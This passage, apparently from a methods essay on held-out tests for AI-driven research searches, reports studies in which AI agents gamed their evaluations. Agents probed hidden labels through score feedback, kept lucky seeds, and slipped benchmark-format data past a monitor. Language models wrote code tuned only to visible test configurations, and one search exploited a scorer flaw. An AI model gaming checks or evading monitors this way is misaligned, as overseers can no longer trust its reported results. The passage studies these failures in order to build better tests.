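The agents in the August study had less opportunity to find shortcuts because they never saw a benchmark question. They still knew the benchmarks' names, and in 10 of 1,601 methods an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get the data past the monitor. None of those 10 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard. If one had, it might well have scored well on a hidden set in the same format too. That is a reason to change the hidden set's format when the claim isn't limited to one format.

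Some differences can't be removed from the test because the method depends on them. Wen and colleagues found that their agents' ideas tended to exploit structure in the original data and models, and transferred only where that structure recurred. For instance, a method that relies on the strong model's untrained judgments needs a task on which those judgments are good. If the claim covers tasks where they are poor, the test should include some of those tasks, and a low score on them is a fair result.

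#### When the test is a reduced version

A test can also change the problem by shrinking it. Designers often replace a large model with a small one, or a long task with a short one, because the real thing costs too much to run. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, faced this with a benchmark of 140 tasks in which an AI agent tries to improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as an optimizer. Their rules for a valid task include the following:

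- Each task comes with at least three strong methods designed by people, and each of these has to match its published performance when rewritten for the benchmark. Otherwise they reject or revise the task.
- Any reduced setting has to reproduce the published ranking of those methods.
- Each task has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and the final score is again the geometric mean across them.

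The ranking rule makes sense because a reduced test exists only to predict the full one. If method A beats method B on the full test but loses to it on the reduced test, a new method's win on the reduced test is weak evidence that it would win on the full one. The check is weak with few methods. A test that ranked three methods at random would get the order right one time in six, while with five methods the chance falls to 1 in 120. Two nearly equal methods may also swap places because of noise, so the comparison should use methods that clearly differ in performance.

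I wouldn't apply the ranking rule to a far holdout. If the best defense against added suffixes is the worst against role-play, that change in order is what the far test was meant to detect. A designer who discarded every dataset that reordered the known methods would keep only those where development scores are a good guide. The rule suits tests that stand in for a larger version of themselves, where the correct ranking is already known.

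Lyu and colleagues also give a reason to keep some settings hidden. When they gave two search methods scores from only two of a task's three settings, the visible scores held steady or improved while performance on the hidden setting declined. They conclude that this kind of search needs enough different settings to learn from.

### Whether the test can register a gain

Chen and colleagues studied a failure on a given model only if every safety benchmark for that failure met three conditions:

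- The untrained model scores below 0.9, so there is room to improve.
- It scores above 0.05, because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks some ability the task requires.
- There are at least 25 samples that the scorer can grade independently. A set generated from templates counts by its underlying scenarios, however many rows the templates produce.

A benchmark can meet all of these minimum conditions and still fail to detect a substantial gain. The table shows 95% intervals for the difference between the trained and untrained models when a method closes half the headroom.

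| Untrained score | Trained score | Gain in points, 25 questions | Gain in points, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 47.5 ± 21 | 47.5 ± 8 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 ± 26 | 25 ± 9 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 ± 15 | 5 ± 5 |

With 25 questions, only the gain from the lowest starting point is clearly above zero. With 200, about the average in the study, a rise from 90% to 95% is still borderline. The test would need about 430 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that rise, compared with about 55 for a rise from 50% to 75%. The calculation treats the two models' errors as independent, and comparing the models question by question would usually reduce the number of questions needed.

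The check applies to each model separately. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the small model with the most room to improve, and they note that benchmarks must be chosen again as models become more capable. A dataset on which Gemma-2-2B lies half the time may be useless for a larger model that rarely lies on it. So for the claim about chat models, the designer must first measure the untrained score of every held-out model.

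Tests for side effects also need enough questions. The study rejected a method if its 95% interval on any of three capability tests fell entirely below the untrained model's. Each test had 200 to 300 questions, so a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the deception recipe, yet all ten passed. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't establish that capability is unchanged. Since all ten scores fell, the loss was probably real. A claim that a method works "without making the model less useful" would need a more sensitive test.

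Room to improve doesn't guarantee that anyone knows how to improve. A dataset may have a baseline of 40% and a ceiling that no method can approach, perhaps because some of the labels are wrong. Known methods can help here. The scoring in *MLS-Bench* depends on them: on each metric, the worst known method gets 0 and the best gets 0.5. For a metric with an upper limit, the formula is

score = ((x − worst) / (limit − worst))^γ

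with γ chosen so that the best known method scores exactly 0.5. If known defenses refuse between 60% and 90% of jailbreaks, γ is 2.41, and a new defense that refuses 95% scores 0.72. The scale works only if the known methods differ, so building it shows whether the test can separate a better method from a worse one. Headroom closed requires no such evidence, because it doesn't involve known methods.

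### Measuring distance with a transfer matrix

The classifier-based distance from the previous section measures how different two datasets look, and it is the same in both directions. For a test designer, it is more useful to know how much a method's performance drops when it moves from one dataset to the other. To measure this directly with a transfer matrix, the designer develops a method on each candidate set and tests every method on all the sets.

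Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A2DEPT*, made a small one for a search in which a language model writes and revises entire programs for problems such as vehicle routing. The vehicles must reach each customer within a time window. In one standard benchmark the customers lie in clusters, at random, or in a mixture of the two, and the search produced one program for each layout. The figures are average percentage gaps from the optimum, so lower is better.

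| Developed on | Tested on clustered | Tested on random | Tested on mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 23.05 | 32.52 | 28.77 |
| Random | 24.37 | 28.40 | 26.07 |
| Mixed | 25.87 | 31.07 | 28.50 |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out that no program's performance collapses on an unfamiliar layout, and that the program developed on random layouts has the best average across the three tests. They take this as a sign that the search finds strategies that transfer.

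Reading along a row can mislead, because the layouts differ in difficulty. The program developed on clustered customers goes from a gap of 23.05 on clustered layouts to 32.52 on random ones, which looks like a loss of 9.5 points. But random layouts are harder for all three programs, and even the one developed on them has a gap of 28.40. Only the remaining 4.1 points are a loss from developing on the wrong layout. Subtracting the home program's result from each column gives the loss for every pair:

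| Developed on | Loss on clustered | Loss on random | Loss on mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | – | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Random | 1.3 | – | −2.4 |
| Mixed | 2.8 | 2.7 | – |

A program loses 4.1 points when moved from clustered to random customers and 1.3 when moved the other way. Taken at face value, random layouts would be a demanding holdout for a search on clustered ones, while clustered layouts would be a fairly easy holdout for a search on random ones. Mixed layouts would hardly test a program developed on random ones, since it did better on them than the program developed for them.

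That negative loss also suggests that the results are noisy. The matrix has only one program for each layout, and a second search might have found a better or worse one. On a related routing problem, repeated runs of the same system had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If that holds here, the difference between two programs has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, and even the 4.1-point loss could be due to chance. Repeating each development run several times would make such a matrix more reliable.

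For a safety search, the designer would fill in the matrix with published training methods before the agents start. For example, four candidate datasets, three methods and three seeds would require 36 training runs, ignoring tuning, and each trained model would be tested on all four datasets. At the half hour per run that Chen and colleagues allowed, training would take 18 GPU-hours, compared with about 75 for the roughly 150 methods in one of their searches.

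The results bear on steps 4 and 5 as well as on distance. If methods developed on a dataset gain nothing on it, the dataset probably can't register a gain and should be dropped. If those methods gain a lot but methods from the intended development set gain nothing, the dataset may be very far away or may involve another mechanism, and the designer should read some of the model's responses to find out which. If methods developed on other datasets keep part of their gain on this one, it makes a good far holdout. If they keep all of it, the dataset is a near holdout for methods of this kind, however different the questions look.

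These distances depend on the methods used to measure them. A search may find a method that relies on something the published ones ignore, and its performance may drop much more or much less between the same two benchmarks. The designer also has to keep the matrix away from the agents. In the August study, the agents could read a shared survey of the literature and search the web, so a table of how known methods perform on the hidden benchmark would have revealed its name and which methods do well on it.

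## New seeds, samples and settings

A transfer matrix takes dozens of training runs, so many designers start with tests that need less compute. They retrain the winning method with new random seeds, score it on fresh questions from the same source, or change a setting such as the problem size. These near holdouts reveal when a development score is misleading because the method had a lucky seed, the search fitted particular test items, or the method works only at the exact settings the search scored. They don't reveal flaws they share with the development set.

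### Lucky seeds and memorized items

The April 2026 weak-to-strong study produced an extreme case of seed selection. Wen and colleagues had set no limit on scoring. One agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle, adding more luck to the score each round.

A model trained with a particular seed can score well because that training run produced a better model, or because the model's mistakes happen to fall on questions that aren't in the test. Fresh questions remove only the second kind of luck. Retraining with fresh seeds removes both, though the effect of any tuning of the recipe to the old questions remains. A company that ships one trained model keeps the benefit of a good training run, so it mainly needs fresh questions. A paper that recommends a training recipe also needs results from fresh seeds,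 because readers who use the recipe should expect an average run.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built a seed check into an automated search for spacecraft controllers. Their agent proposes changes on the strength of single noisy runs, but the system credits a result only after three checks:

1. It measures how much the score on the problem varies from seed to seed.
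2. It retrains the best configuration with fresh seeds and requires the gain to exceed that noise by a fixed margin.
3. It undoes the agent's changes one at a time to find out which ones the gain depends on.

On both problems, a rendezvous and a docking, the final controller passed by many standard deviations. Confirming a smaller gain takes more reruns. Suppose a method seems to gain 3 points over a baseline, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2. With three seeds each, the 95% interval for the gain is about ±4.5 points, so the true gain could be zero. With eight seeds each, the interval is about ±2.1 points, which excludes zero.

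The search also has a seed, so the same agent can find different methods when it is run again on the same problem. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search strategies 40 times each on five optimization tasks. On one task, planning data broadcasts between cloud providers, the EvoX strategy had the worst expected score from a single run but the best when they kept the top result of 40. A team that compares two search systems on one run each may therefore pick the wrong one.

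The usual remedy for memorized items is to hide them and return only scores, but scores can also reveal labels. Wen and colleagues' agents took the five test examples they were least sure of, changed the predicted label of one at a time, and checked whether the PGR rose. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very tight, around 10 submissions in hundreds of hours of search. Labels learned this way don't help on a fresh sample if the agents never receive scores on it.

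Another check, devised by Bertran and colleagues, needs no extra data. A fresh agent tries to reproduce a result from a short description. They also applied this check to the agents that had direct access to the development examples, using descriptions of up to 128 tokens. The fresh agent fell short at all 38 checkpoints with badly inflated scores, and at only 6 of the other 64. The check would not catch the failures described below, because a shortcut such as "choose the most common answer" fits in a short description, unlike hundreds of memorized answers.

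### Shortcuts that survive a new sample

The math shortcut from the weak-to-strong study, choosing the most frequent answer, could also raise scores on the harder contest problems in the out-of-distribution split. In an invented example, language models write 20 solutions to each problem. On an ordinary problem, 12 solutions reach the right answer and the other 8 are spread over several wrong ones. On a contest problem, only 6 are right, but no wrong answer appears more than three times. The right answer is the most common on both problems, so a method that accepts solutions with the most common answer and rejects the rest labels all 20 solutions to each problem correctly, without checking any reasoning.

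Moving to contest problems changes how many solutions are correct, but the shortcut keeps working because it only requires the wrong answers to be scattered. A test with one solution per problem would expose the shortcut immediately, even with the same subject and difficulty, because there would be no matching answers to count.

The coding testbed had a similar weakness. Wen and colleagues had taken solutions from several language models so that one model's style would not reveal the labels, and they had balanced right and wrong solutions at every difficulty level. The agents grouped the solutions by model anyway, and if the same models wrote the solutions to the harder problems, the grouping would work there too. Agents also wrote unit tests and ran the solutions, which bypassed both the weak teacher and the strong student. This works on almost any coding dataset, however new, because it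 finds the correct labels by legitimate means, but it doesn't solve the problem of learning from a weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted any of these tricks.

A near holdout can also fail to catch a flaw in the scorer. One of Oved and colleagues' tasks was to schedule 100 database transactions as quickly as possible. The official scorer checked that a schedule contained no repeats, but not that it contained every transaction. In 2 of 40 runs, one strategy found programs that scheduled a single transaction and skipped the other 99, and its best score was more than four times any earlier result. Oved and colleagues had rescored each run's best program to remove the luck of a single random workload, but the exploit survived because it passed the scorer's checks on every workload. Running more seeds did help expose the flaw, which a single run would probably have missed.

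### Hidden settings in a search for fast GPU code

Changing a setting is usually a larger step than drawing new items. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tested what it reveals on two suites of programming tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Each task asks for a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The tasks have nothing to do with safety, but they make failures unusually easy to explain, because anyone can read the winning code. The search works as follows:

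1. A language model reads the task description, the best program so far and its results, and writes a new version.
2. The system runs that version on three visible configurations, such as three problem sizes, and returns its speed and correctness on each.
3. The new version replaces the old one if its score is higher. The score is the geometric mean of its speeds, each as a fraction of the hardware's limit, or zero if any output is wrong.
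4. After 10 to 15 rounds in most cases, the system runs the final program on one hidden configuration.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 completed 65 searches between them, with no instruction to game the test. In 53, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the visible configurations. Of those 53 wins, 16 (30%) failed to transfer, meaning the program gained less than 5% on the hidden configuration or gave wrong output. If the wins were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would be about 20% to 44%.

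Gallego sorts the failures into four modes:

| Mode | Cases | Example | Visible speedup | Hidden speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tuned only for the visible configurations | 9 | Opus 4.7, one round of a cryptographic proof | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| B: wrong code in a part the search never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a lookup proof | 36.5× | Wrong output |
| C: prepared for a hidden configuration named in the task | 4, counted as transfers | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a hash function | 10.4× | 15.7× |
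| D: fitted to the statistics of the visible data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting curve points into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |

In the example of mode A, the program multiplies tables of numbers. All the visible configurations had two tables, while the hidden one had three and used a different number system. Opus wrote a fast path for two tables, which it called "the benchmark case", and left slower general code for everything else. Compared with the starting program, the result was eight times as fast on the visible configurations and 10% slower on the hidden one.

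The search tested the mode B program in only one of the two number systems it had to support. Gemini wrote code for both, but a constant in the untested code was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion. GPT-5.5 got the constant right on the same task, and its program kept a 27.2× speedup on the hidden configuration.

Mode C came from a mistake in writing the tasks. Three task descriptions revealed the hidden configuration. One of them named a hash function, and Gemini wrote a special branch for it, which let the program pass the hidden test.

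In Mode D, the visible data spread points evenly over the buckets, so Gemini assigned one worker to each bucket. In the hidden data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, and all the other workers had to wait for the one assigned to it. This mode involves no special branch.

The other two failures were benign. In one, Opus made a wave simulation 1.26× as fast on the visible sizes but no faster on the hidden one, where the starting program was already close to the hardware's limit. That left little room for improvement, as when an untrained model already scores 97% on a safety benchmark.

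#### Removing the hidden configuration from the prompt

Gallego reran the three tasks whose descriptions had disclosed their hidden configurations, once with the original descriptions and once with the disclosures removed. With three models, that made 18 searches. Four of the nine winners under the original descriptions had a branch for the hidden configuration. None of those four model-task pairs produced such a branch when the disclosures were removed.

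The experiment gives stronger evidence that disclosure caused the special branches than that it raised the pass rate. Seven of nine programs passed the hidden test with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. When the disclosure was removed, GPT-5.5's speedup on the hidden version of a lattice-cryptography task fell from 2.31× to 0.68×. Gallego takes this as evidence that the disclosure had concealed a real failure. But the other two models improved on the same task, one from 0.54× to 2.17× and the other from wrong output to 2.29×. With a single search per cell, some of these changes may be chance.

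#### How firm the 30% is

Timing noise makes some of the failures uncertain. Gallego (2026), in *Metal-Sci*, the paper that introduced the scientific suite, warns that speeds on hidden sizes, measured as a share of the hardware limit, can shift by tens of percentage points between sessions as the chip heats up and its cache fills. On a heat-flow task, two programs that had gained nothing on the visible sizes measured 0.82× and 0.86× on the hidden one, which gives some idea of the noise. A fall from 8.14× to 0.90× is far too large to be noise, but a fall from 1.09× to 0.88×, also counted among the 16, is much weaker evidence.

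Sorting the failures into modes also takes judgment. One language model graded the failures, and a second, which did not see the first one's grades, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. They agreed on 18 of 21 when the choice was only between gaming and benign.

Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches with fresh sampling from the model. The search behind the 8.14× case again produced a large visible gain and a hidden speed of about 0.89×, but the new program had no branch for two tables. Opus had instead tuned the arithmetic for the visible number system only. The second search found no speedup, and the third reproduced a program that transferred well. Because a new search seed can produce a different shortcut with the same result, agreement between reruns is poor evidence that the result will transfer.

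### Six rules for hidden tests

Gallego draws six rules from the failures:

1. Check the task description for anything that identifies the hidden test. At least one model exploited each of the three leaks.
2. Treat a guessable axis as already compromised. If the hidden value comes from a short public list, a model can prepare for the whole list without seeing the test.
3. Don't rely on instructions that forbid gaming. One task prohibited fixing configuration values in advance, so the winning program read the value at run time, as required, and then branched on it.
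4. Know what code inspection will miss. A text search finds explicit branches on configuration values, but Opus wrote one program with no such branch that ran at 0.34× on its hidden configuration. The hidden configuration used a shared routine 15 times per thread instead of 3, and the program ran out of fast memory.
5. Measure performance on the hidden test as well as correctness. Eight of the nine mode A programs gave correct output while running slower than the starting program.
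6. Report the cause of each failure alongside the failure rate. Counting the four mode C cases as failures and leaving out the two benign ones would change the 30% to 34%.

For a safety method, the fifth rule means that a defense should have to improve the refusal rate on the hidden set, not merely produce sensible replies there. The sixth rule takes the most work because someone has to read each failure. That is feasible for 16 programs, but with thousands of conversations a designer would have to read only a sample.

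### How much feedback can inflate a score

Gallego also proves a limit on how far a search can inflate its development score, given how much feedback it receives. Suppose the agent receives k bits in total, the development set has N independent items, and each item's score lies in a range of width B. With probability at least 1 − β, no method that the agent tries has a development score more than r above its true average, where

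r = B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N)

The bound therefore grows roughly as √(k/N). The proof has three steps:

1. Once the agent's own random choices are fixed, its next proposal depends only on the feedback so far.
2. There are only so many feedback sequences of k bits, so the agent could have proposed at most about 2^(k+1) different methods, all determined before anyone drew the data.
3. For any one of those methods, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) limits the chance that luck inflates its score by r. Adding up the chances over all the methods gives β.

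The kernel searches had only three visible configurations. Even if the agent had learned one bit per round for ten rounds, r would be 1.33 times the range of possible scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. At that rate, the designer would need about 530 configurations to reduce r to a tenth of the range. The real searches returned detailed speeds, which raises the requirement to about 67,000.

A matching lower bound shows that the √(k/N) rate can't be improved in general. Gallego constructs a search that uses only comparisons showing whether one program scores at least as well as another. The search pairs up types of item and finds which type in each pair is more common in the development set. It then builds a program that does well on the more common type and equally badly on the other, which raises the development score without changing the true average. In a simulation with 48 items,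 six yes-or-no answers inflated the score by 14 points out of 100.

Real searches rarely come close to this worst case. Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether each model beat the best so far, and on all eight datasets the agents did as well as they did with full scores, or slightly better. Their version of the bound is tighter because it counts only the possible positions of the improvements. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 items, it limits the error to 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

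A safety search is harder to certify. With 150 methods and a benchmark of 200 questions, roughly the scale of the ten-failure study, Gallego's bound at one bit per method allows 52 points of inflation. The bound from Bertran and colleagues allows 27 points if there are seven improvements, and lowering this second bound to 5 points would take about 5,800 questions. Neither bound predicts the actual inflation. A fresh near holdout of a few hundred questions would measure it directly, with far fewer questions.

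Both bounds also assume that the items are a random sample from the conditions the claim covers. They limit the selection gap but not the shift gap.

### Guessable axes

A hidden configuration can be far from the visible ones and still be a poor test if a model can anticipate it. In the lattice-cryptography task, the hidden configuration changed the arithmetic substantially, but its modulus is one of a few in published standards. A model that can recall those standards can write a code branch for each modulus. Even with the disclosures removed, GPT-5.5 prepared for the hidden output width of another hash task, because that width is also standard.

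Two of the more effective hidden configurations were close to the visible ones. In a magnetism simulation, the visible grids were 256, 1,024 and 2,048 cells wide and the hidden one was 1,536. In a fluid simulation, the visible grids were 64, 128 and 256 cells wide and the hidden one was 192. Both hidden sizes were within the range the search had covered, but GPT-5.5 had written special code for the visible sizes, which were all powers of two. In a third task with a similar result, the visible problems had 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and the hidden one had 24. Opus had written separate code for each visible number of dimensions and used the code for 32 for any other number, so its answers for 24 were wrong.

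Gallego's theory explains why an unpredictable value helps. If the hidden size is equally likely to be any of 100,000 values, a program with special branches for 20 of them has a 1 in 5,000 chance of including the right one. If it comes from a list of five, five branches cover everything. More precisely, when a program can only name individual values, the expected inflation of its score is at most

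2σL × √(μ/N)

Here L is the number of values named in the program, μ is the probability of the most likely value, N is again the number of items, and σ is the most a branch can change the score. A long list of equally likely values makes μ very small.

The result doesn't cover programs that branch on ranges, such as "any size below 1,000", and Gallego's simulations show that such rules can still inflate scores on an unpredictable axis. It also doesn't protect against mode D, where the method depends on how the data are distributed without identifying a configuration. The designer needs unpredictable values to defeat guessing and different kinds of data to find the other failures.

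Preparing for every value on a list can be legitimate. On the hash task, Opus ran both disclosed widths through the same well-tuned code and was 17.3× as fast on the visible width and 17.5× as fast on the hidden one. If users will only ever need the standard widths, they want a program that handles all of them well. A guessable axis is a problem when the claim extends to values that nobody could have listed.

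### From GPU code to safety tests

Gallego suggests that the same failures could occur wherever a solution is code and the test has adjustable parameters, but leaves that for later work. Applying the lesson to safety training is a further inference that no experiment described here tests directly.

Safety tests seem guessable. An agent that has read the literature can write a short list of the best-known jailbreak benchmarks and the usual attack families. StrongREJECT, the hidden jailbreak benchmark in the ten-failure study, would be on most such lists. An agent could generate training data in the style of each candidate without knowing which one the designer had chosen.

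Publicly available safety datasets also resemble one another. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly identical to another request in the set. At a looser threshold for similarity, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench has fewer duplicates, but both sets rely heavily on openly alarming words and phrases. A model that learned to refuse any request with such wording would pass a fresh sample from AdvBench and probably do well on HarmBench. StrongREJECT may have the same problem, since Golchin and Wetter list it among the datasets derived from these two.

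The comparison with GPU code is inexact in two ways. A kernel can read its configuration as a number, whereas a language model has to recognize a benchmark from its wording, so a narrow branch is harder to learn. And a defense trained on every known attack is still useful, because many attackers will use known attacks. The inference is strongest for claims about unpublished attacks. There is also little sign so far of agents preparing for particular benchmarks. The ten-failure study found very few methods that copied a benchmark's format, although its monitor could have missed subtler preparation.

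If the inference holds, a small set of new, unpublished items is more useful to a designer than a well-known benchmark that the search did not use. Removing near-duplicates first would give a more accurate sample size. For adjustable settings, such as conversation length or the position of an injected instruction in a document, the designer can draw values at random from a wide range after the search ends. This takes almost no effort, but it can't make up for items that all share the same alarming vocabulary.

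### Which direction to move a setting

A change of setting can be informative in one direction and nearly useless in the other. Pirazzini and Lange (2026), in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, used an automated search to speed up least squares, the standard way to fit a linear relationship to data. The search rewarded speed as long as the fitting error was within a set tolerance of the best possible. For one test, they set the tolerance at 10⁻⁴ (one part in 10,000) and developed an algorithm on a mixture of two kinds of problem. They then varied the problem size, the numerical difficulty and the tolerance.

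The algorithm beat every standard method across the sizes and difficulties Pirazzini and Lange tried. It still worked at looser tolerances but failed to reach the required accuracy at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. They call this generalization "one-sided".

The scoring rule probably explains the pattern. It gave no credit for accuracy beyond 10⁻⁴, and the extra accuracy took time to compute, so the rule favored removing it. An answer accurate to 10⁻⁴ also satisfies a tolerance of 10⁻², so a designer who tested only looser tolerances would have seen every test pass and learned little about accuracy.

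Safety searches with a pass mark could behave in the same way, though this too is an inference. Suppose a search looks for the filter that uses the fewest resources while stopping 95% of attackers who have 10 attempts each. A test with 5 attempts is easier than the one the filter has already passed, while a test with 100 shows whether the search removed protection that wasn't needed at 10. A search that rewards every additional refusal is less likely to remove such protection. In either case, the designer should work out which direction is harder and put at least one hidden setting there.

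Some changes to test problems affect results far more than others. Pirazzini and Lange changed the structure of the test problems for another algorithm, which was developed at the same tolerance and works from a sample of the data's rows. Changing the spread of the matrix's singular values and the size of the unavoidable error made no difference. The algorithm passed all 75 runs on problems where information was spread evenly over the rows, but failed all 60 runs on problems where a few rows carried most of the information.

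They then replaced 2 of the search's 10 development problems with difficult ones and repeated the search. The new algorithm passed 50 of the 60 difficult runs, missed the target by less than a factor of three on the others, and took about 6% longer on the original type of problem. A designer who finds such a failure can often fix it the same way, but the difficult condition is then part of the development set, so the final test needs a different condition.

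## New datasets, task types and attack families

Changing seeds or problem sizes does not change the task. People usually also want to know whether a method works on other datasets, on other types of tasks, or against new attacks. Several studies have tested this. Their results range from almost complete transfer to a case where training made a model much less safe.

### From chat to math and code

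In the April 2026 weak-to-strong study, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat testbed. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 at best after spending seven days tuning four existing methods on the same data. Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' chat methods to the math and code testbeds. They allowed hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) to be tuned for each new task, but did not allow components to be added, removed or redesigned.

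The best method kept nearly all of its performance on math, with a PGR of 0.94, but only about half on code (0.47). The other method scored 0.75 on math, but Anthropic reports that it reduced performance on code, which on the PGR scale means the student ended up less accurate than its weak teacher. Most existing methods score around 0.2 on these testbeds, so 0.47 is still a clear improvement.

Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, the answers the student gives before any training on the task. Those predictions were much weaker on code than on math.

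EM Posterior, an agent-designed method that scored 0.78 on chat, shows how such a dependence can arise. It has the untrained student judge each example under several phrasings, measures how strongly the student leans towards either answer, and then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on examples of that kind. Where the teacher looks unreliable, the training label depends mostly on the student's leaning. If the student is close to guessing, the new labels could easily be worse than the teacher's.

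A designer can check for this problem before running the transfer test by measuring the untrained student's accuracy on the new task. Reporting that accuracy beside the PGR would also help readers who want to use the method elsewhere.

The best method's fall from 0.97 to 0.47 is harder to interpret. Code doesn't seem much harder than chat for weak-to-strong methods in general, since existing methods do about equally badly on both. The best method may also depend on the student's untrained judgments, though less heavily, or it may exploit something particular to chat data. Two tasks are too few to distinguish these explanations or to give much idea of the score on a third.

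### What retuning does to the test

Tuning a method on math means looking at math scores, so math is no longer entirely held out. The resulting inflation is probably small. If the researchers tried 16 equally good settings and the noise in each PGR had a standard deviation of 0.03, picking the best would add about 0.05 by luck. That can't explain a score of 0.94, but it could reverse the order of two methods with similar scores.

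A more serious concern is that users may be unable to tune this way. Calculating PGR requires correct labels, and weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where nobody can supply them. On such a task, a user could keep the chat settings or tune for agreement with the weak teacher, but couldn't tune for PGR. The tuned result therefore shows that good settings exist for math, but not that a user would find them.

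Some tuning is also reasonable. A suitable learning rate can depend on the amount of data and the length of each example, and a sound method shouldn't fail a transfer test because its learning rate needed adjusting. The human baselines were also tuned manually, so allowing tuning makes the comparison fairer. Tuning also makes a failure more informative, because the weaker method's result on code is then hard to blame on settings that suited only chat.

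A designer can get most of both benefits by reporting two scores, one with the development settings unchanged and one after tuning. Tuning and final scoring should use separate parts of the new task's data, and the baseline should get the same number of tuning attempts. The ban on redesign should stay, because without it the researchers would have been developing a new method on math and code, where the agents had already found several ways to get the labels without learning from the teacher.

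### Hallucination detectors on nine datasets and a new task

In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) tested the same methods at three distances from the development data. They searched for hallucination detectors, which were short Python programs that read the internal signals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and returned a score for the model's uncertainty. Most searches began with Sequence Probability, a standard detector based on the probability the model assigns to the whole text. In each of 500 rounds, another language model received a few earlier programs with their scores and wrote two new ones.

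The development set was PopQA, a collection of short factual claims. The score was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random false claim as more uncertain than a random true one, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers ran 10 searches with Claude models and took the three detectors from each that scored best on separate PopQA data. They tested these 30 on fresh PopQA claims and on eight other datasets of claims, some written by people and some taken from longer AI-generated texts.

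Finally, they tested some of the detectors on selective prediction, where the model answers questions, translates or summarizes, and the detector selects which outputs to withhold. A detector scores 0 if it does no better than withholding at random and 100 if it always withholds the worst outputs first.

The table shows the gain over Sequence Probability for the detector that did best on the claim tests and for the one ranked 15th of 30. The gains on the eight datasets are calculated from the published averages and are approximate.

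| Test | What is new | Best detector | 15th detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh PopQA claims | Sample | +9 points | +7 points |
| Eight other claim datasets | Dataset | +4 points | +3 points |
| Selective prediction | Task and metric | −0.1 points | −0.7 points |

The first two rows of the "best" column overstate performance, because the best detectors were chosen by their results on those same tests. Seleznyov and colleagues treat the 15th as a fairer example. The gain on new datasets is still real, since the best detectors significantly beat Sequence Probability on six of the nine claim datasets and tied on one.

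On selective prediction, Sequence Probability scored 54.4. Of the 13 transferred detectors in the results, one beat it by 0.1, two tied and ten did worse, the lowest scoring 50.4. The two ties are weak evidence about transfer, because those detectors match Sequence Probability almost exactly on every dataset and so are probably close copies of it. Rankings on the claim tests didn't predict rankings on selective prediction, where the best Claude detector was the one that had ranked last on claims.

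Detectors transferred to selective prediction had almost nothing to gain there. When Seleznyov and colleagues ran new searches on that task itself, the resulting detectors only matched the best existing method, at about 54.6, and gained only 0.2 points over Sequence Probability. The best claim detector scored about 0.3 points below the detectors from these new searches, so its lack of a large advantage is weak evidence of a failure to transfer. The weakest detectors lost about 4 points, which looks much more like such a failure.

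Some gains and losses also cancel out in the averages. The best claim detector beat Sequence Probability on all four translation sets and on math problems, where the answers were longest, but lost 3 points on conversational questions. Answer length alone therefore doesn't explain the poor transfer. Seleznyov and colleagues suggest that learning to separate true claims from false ones doesn't teach a detector to grade quality, such as how good a summary is.

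Some detectors also relied on where in a claim the improbable words fell. The lowest scorer, written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, treated a claim as doubtful if its words became less probable towards the end. That may be useful in a claim of 10 to 25 tokens, but there is little reason to expect it to work in a translation.

Simpler methods did not transfer better here. The instructions set a limit of three features. The gpt-oss model stayed within it, while the Claude models usually used 10 to 30. On selective prediction, the Claude detectors averaged 54.1 and the gpt-oss detectors 52.2.

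### When two attacks belong to different families

Testing a defense also requires deciding how the held-out attacks should differ from the development attacks. They can make a different harmful request, use different wording, reach the model through a different channel (such as a web page instead of the user's message) or rely on a different technique. Only a change of technique makes a new attack family. A role-play attack with a new character and plot still relies on having the model answer as someone else, so a defense that has learned to judge the request regardless of who is supposed to be speaking should handle it as well as earlier role-play attacks. New wording of a known technique is therefore a near test, like a fresh sample of questions.

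Whether a defense that stops one attack can be expected to stop another depends on the defense. An encoded request and a plain one are different problems for a filter that matches words, but may be the same problem for a model that decodes the text before judging it.

Research on this question predates language-model agents. In 2019, Daniel Kang and colleagues introduced a set of attacks on image classifiers, including simulated fog and snow, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They found that existing defenses, mostly built to resist small changes to pixels, gave little protection against attacks they hadn't been trained on. The later MultiRobustBench results are consistent with this finding, since no classifier beat random guessing against its worst attack.

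#### Comparing attacks across models

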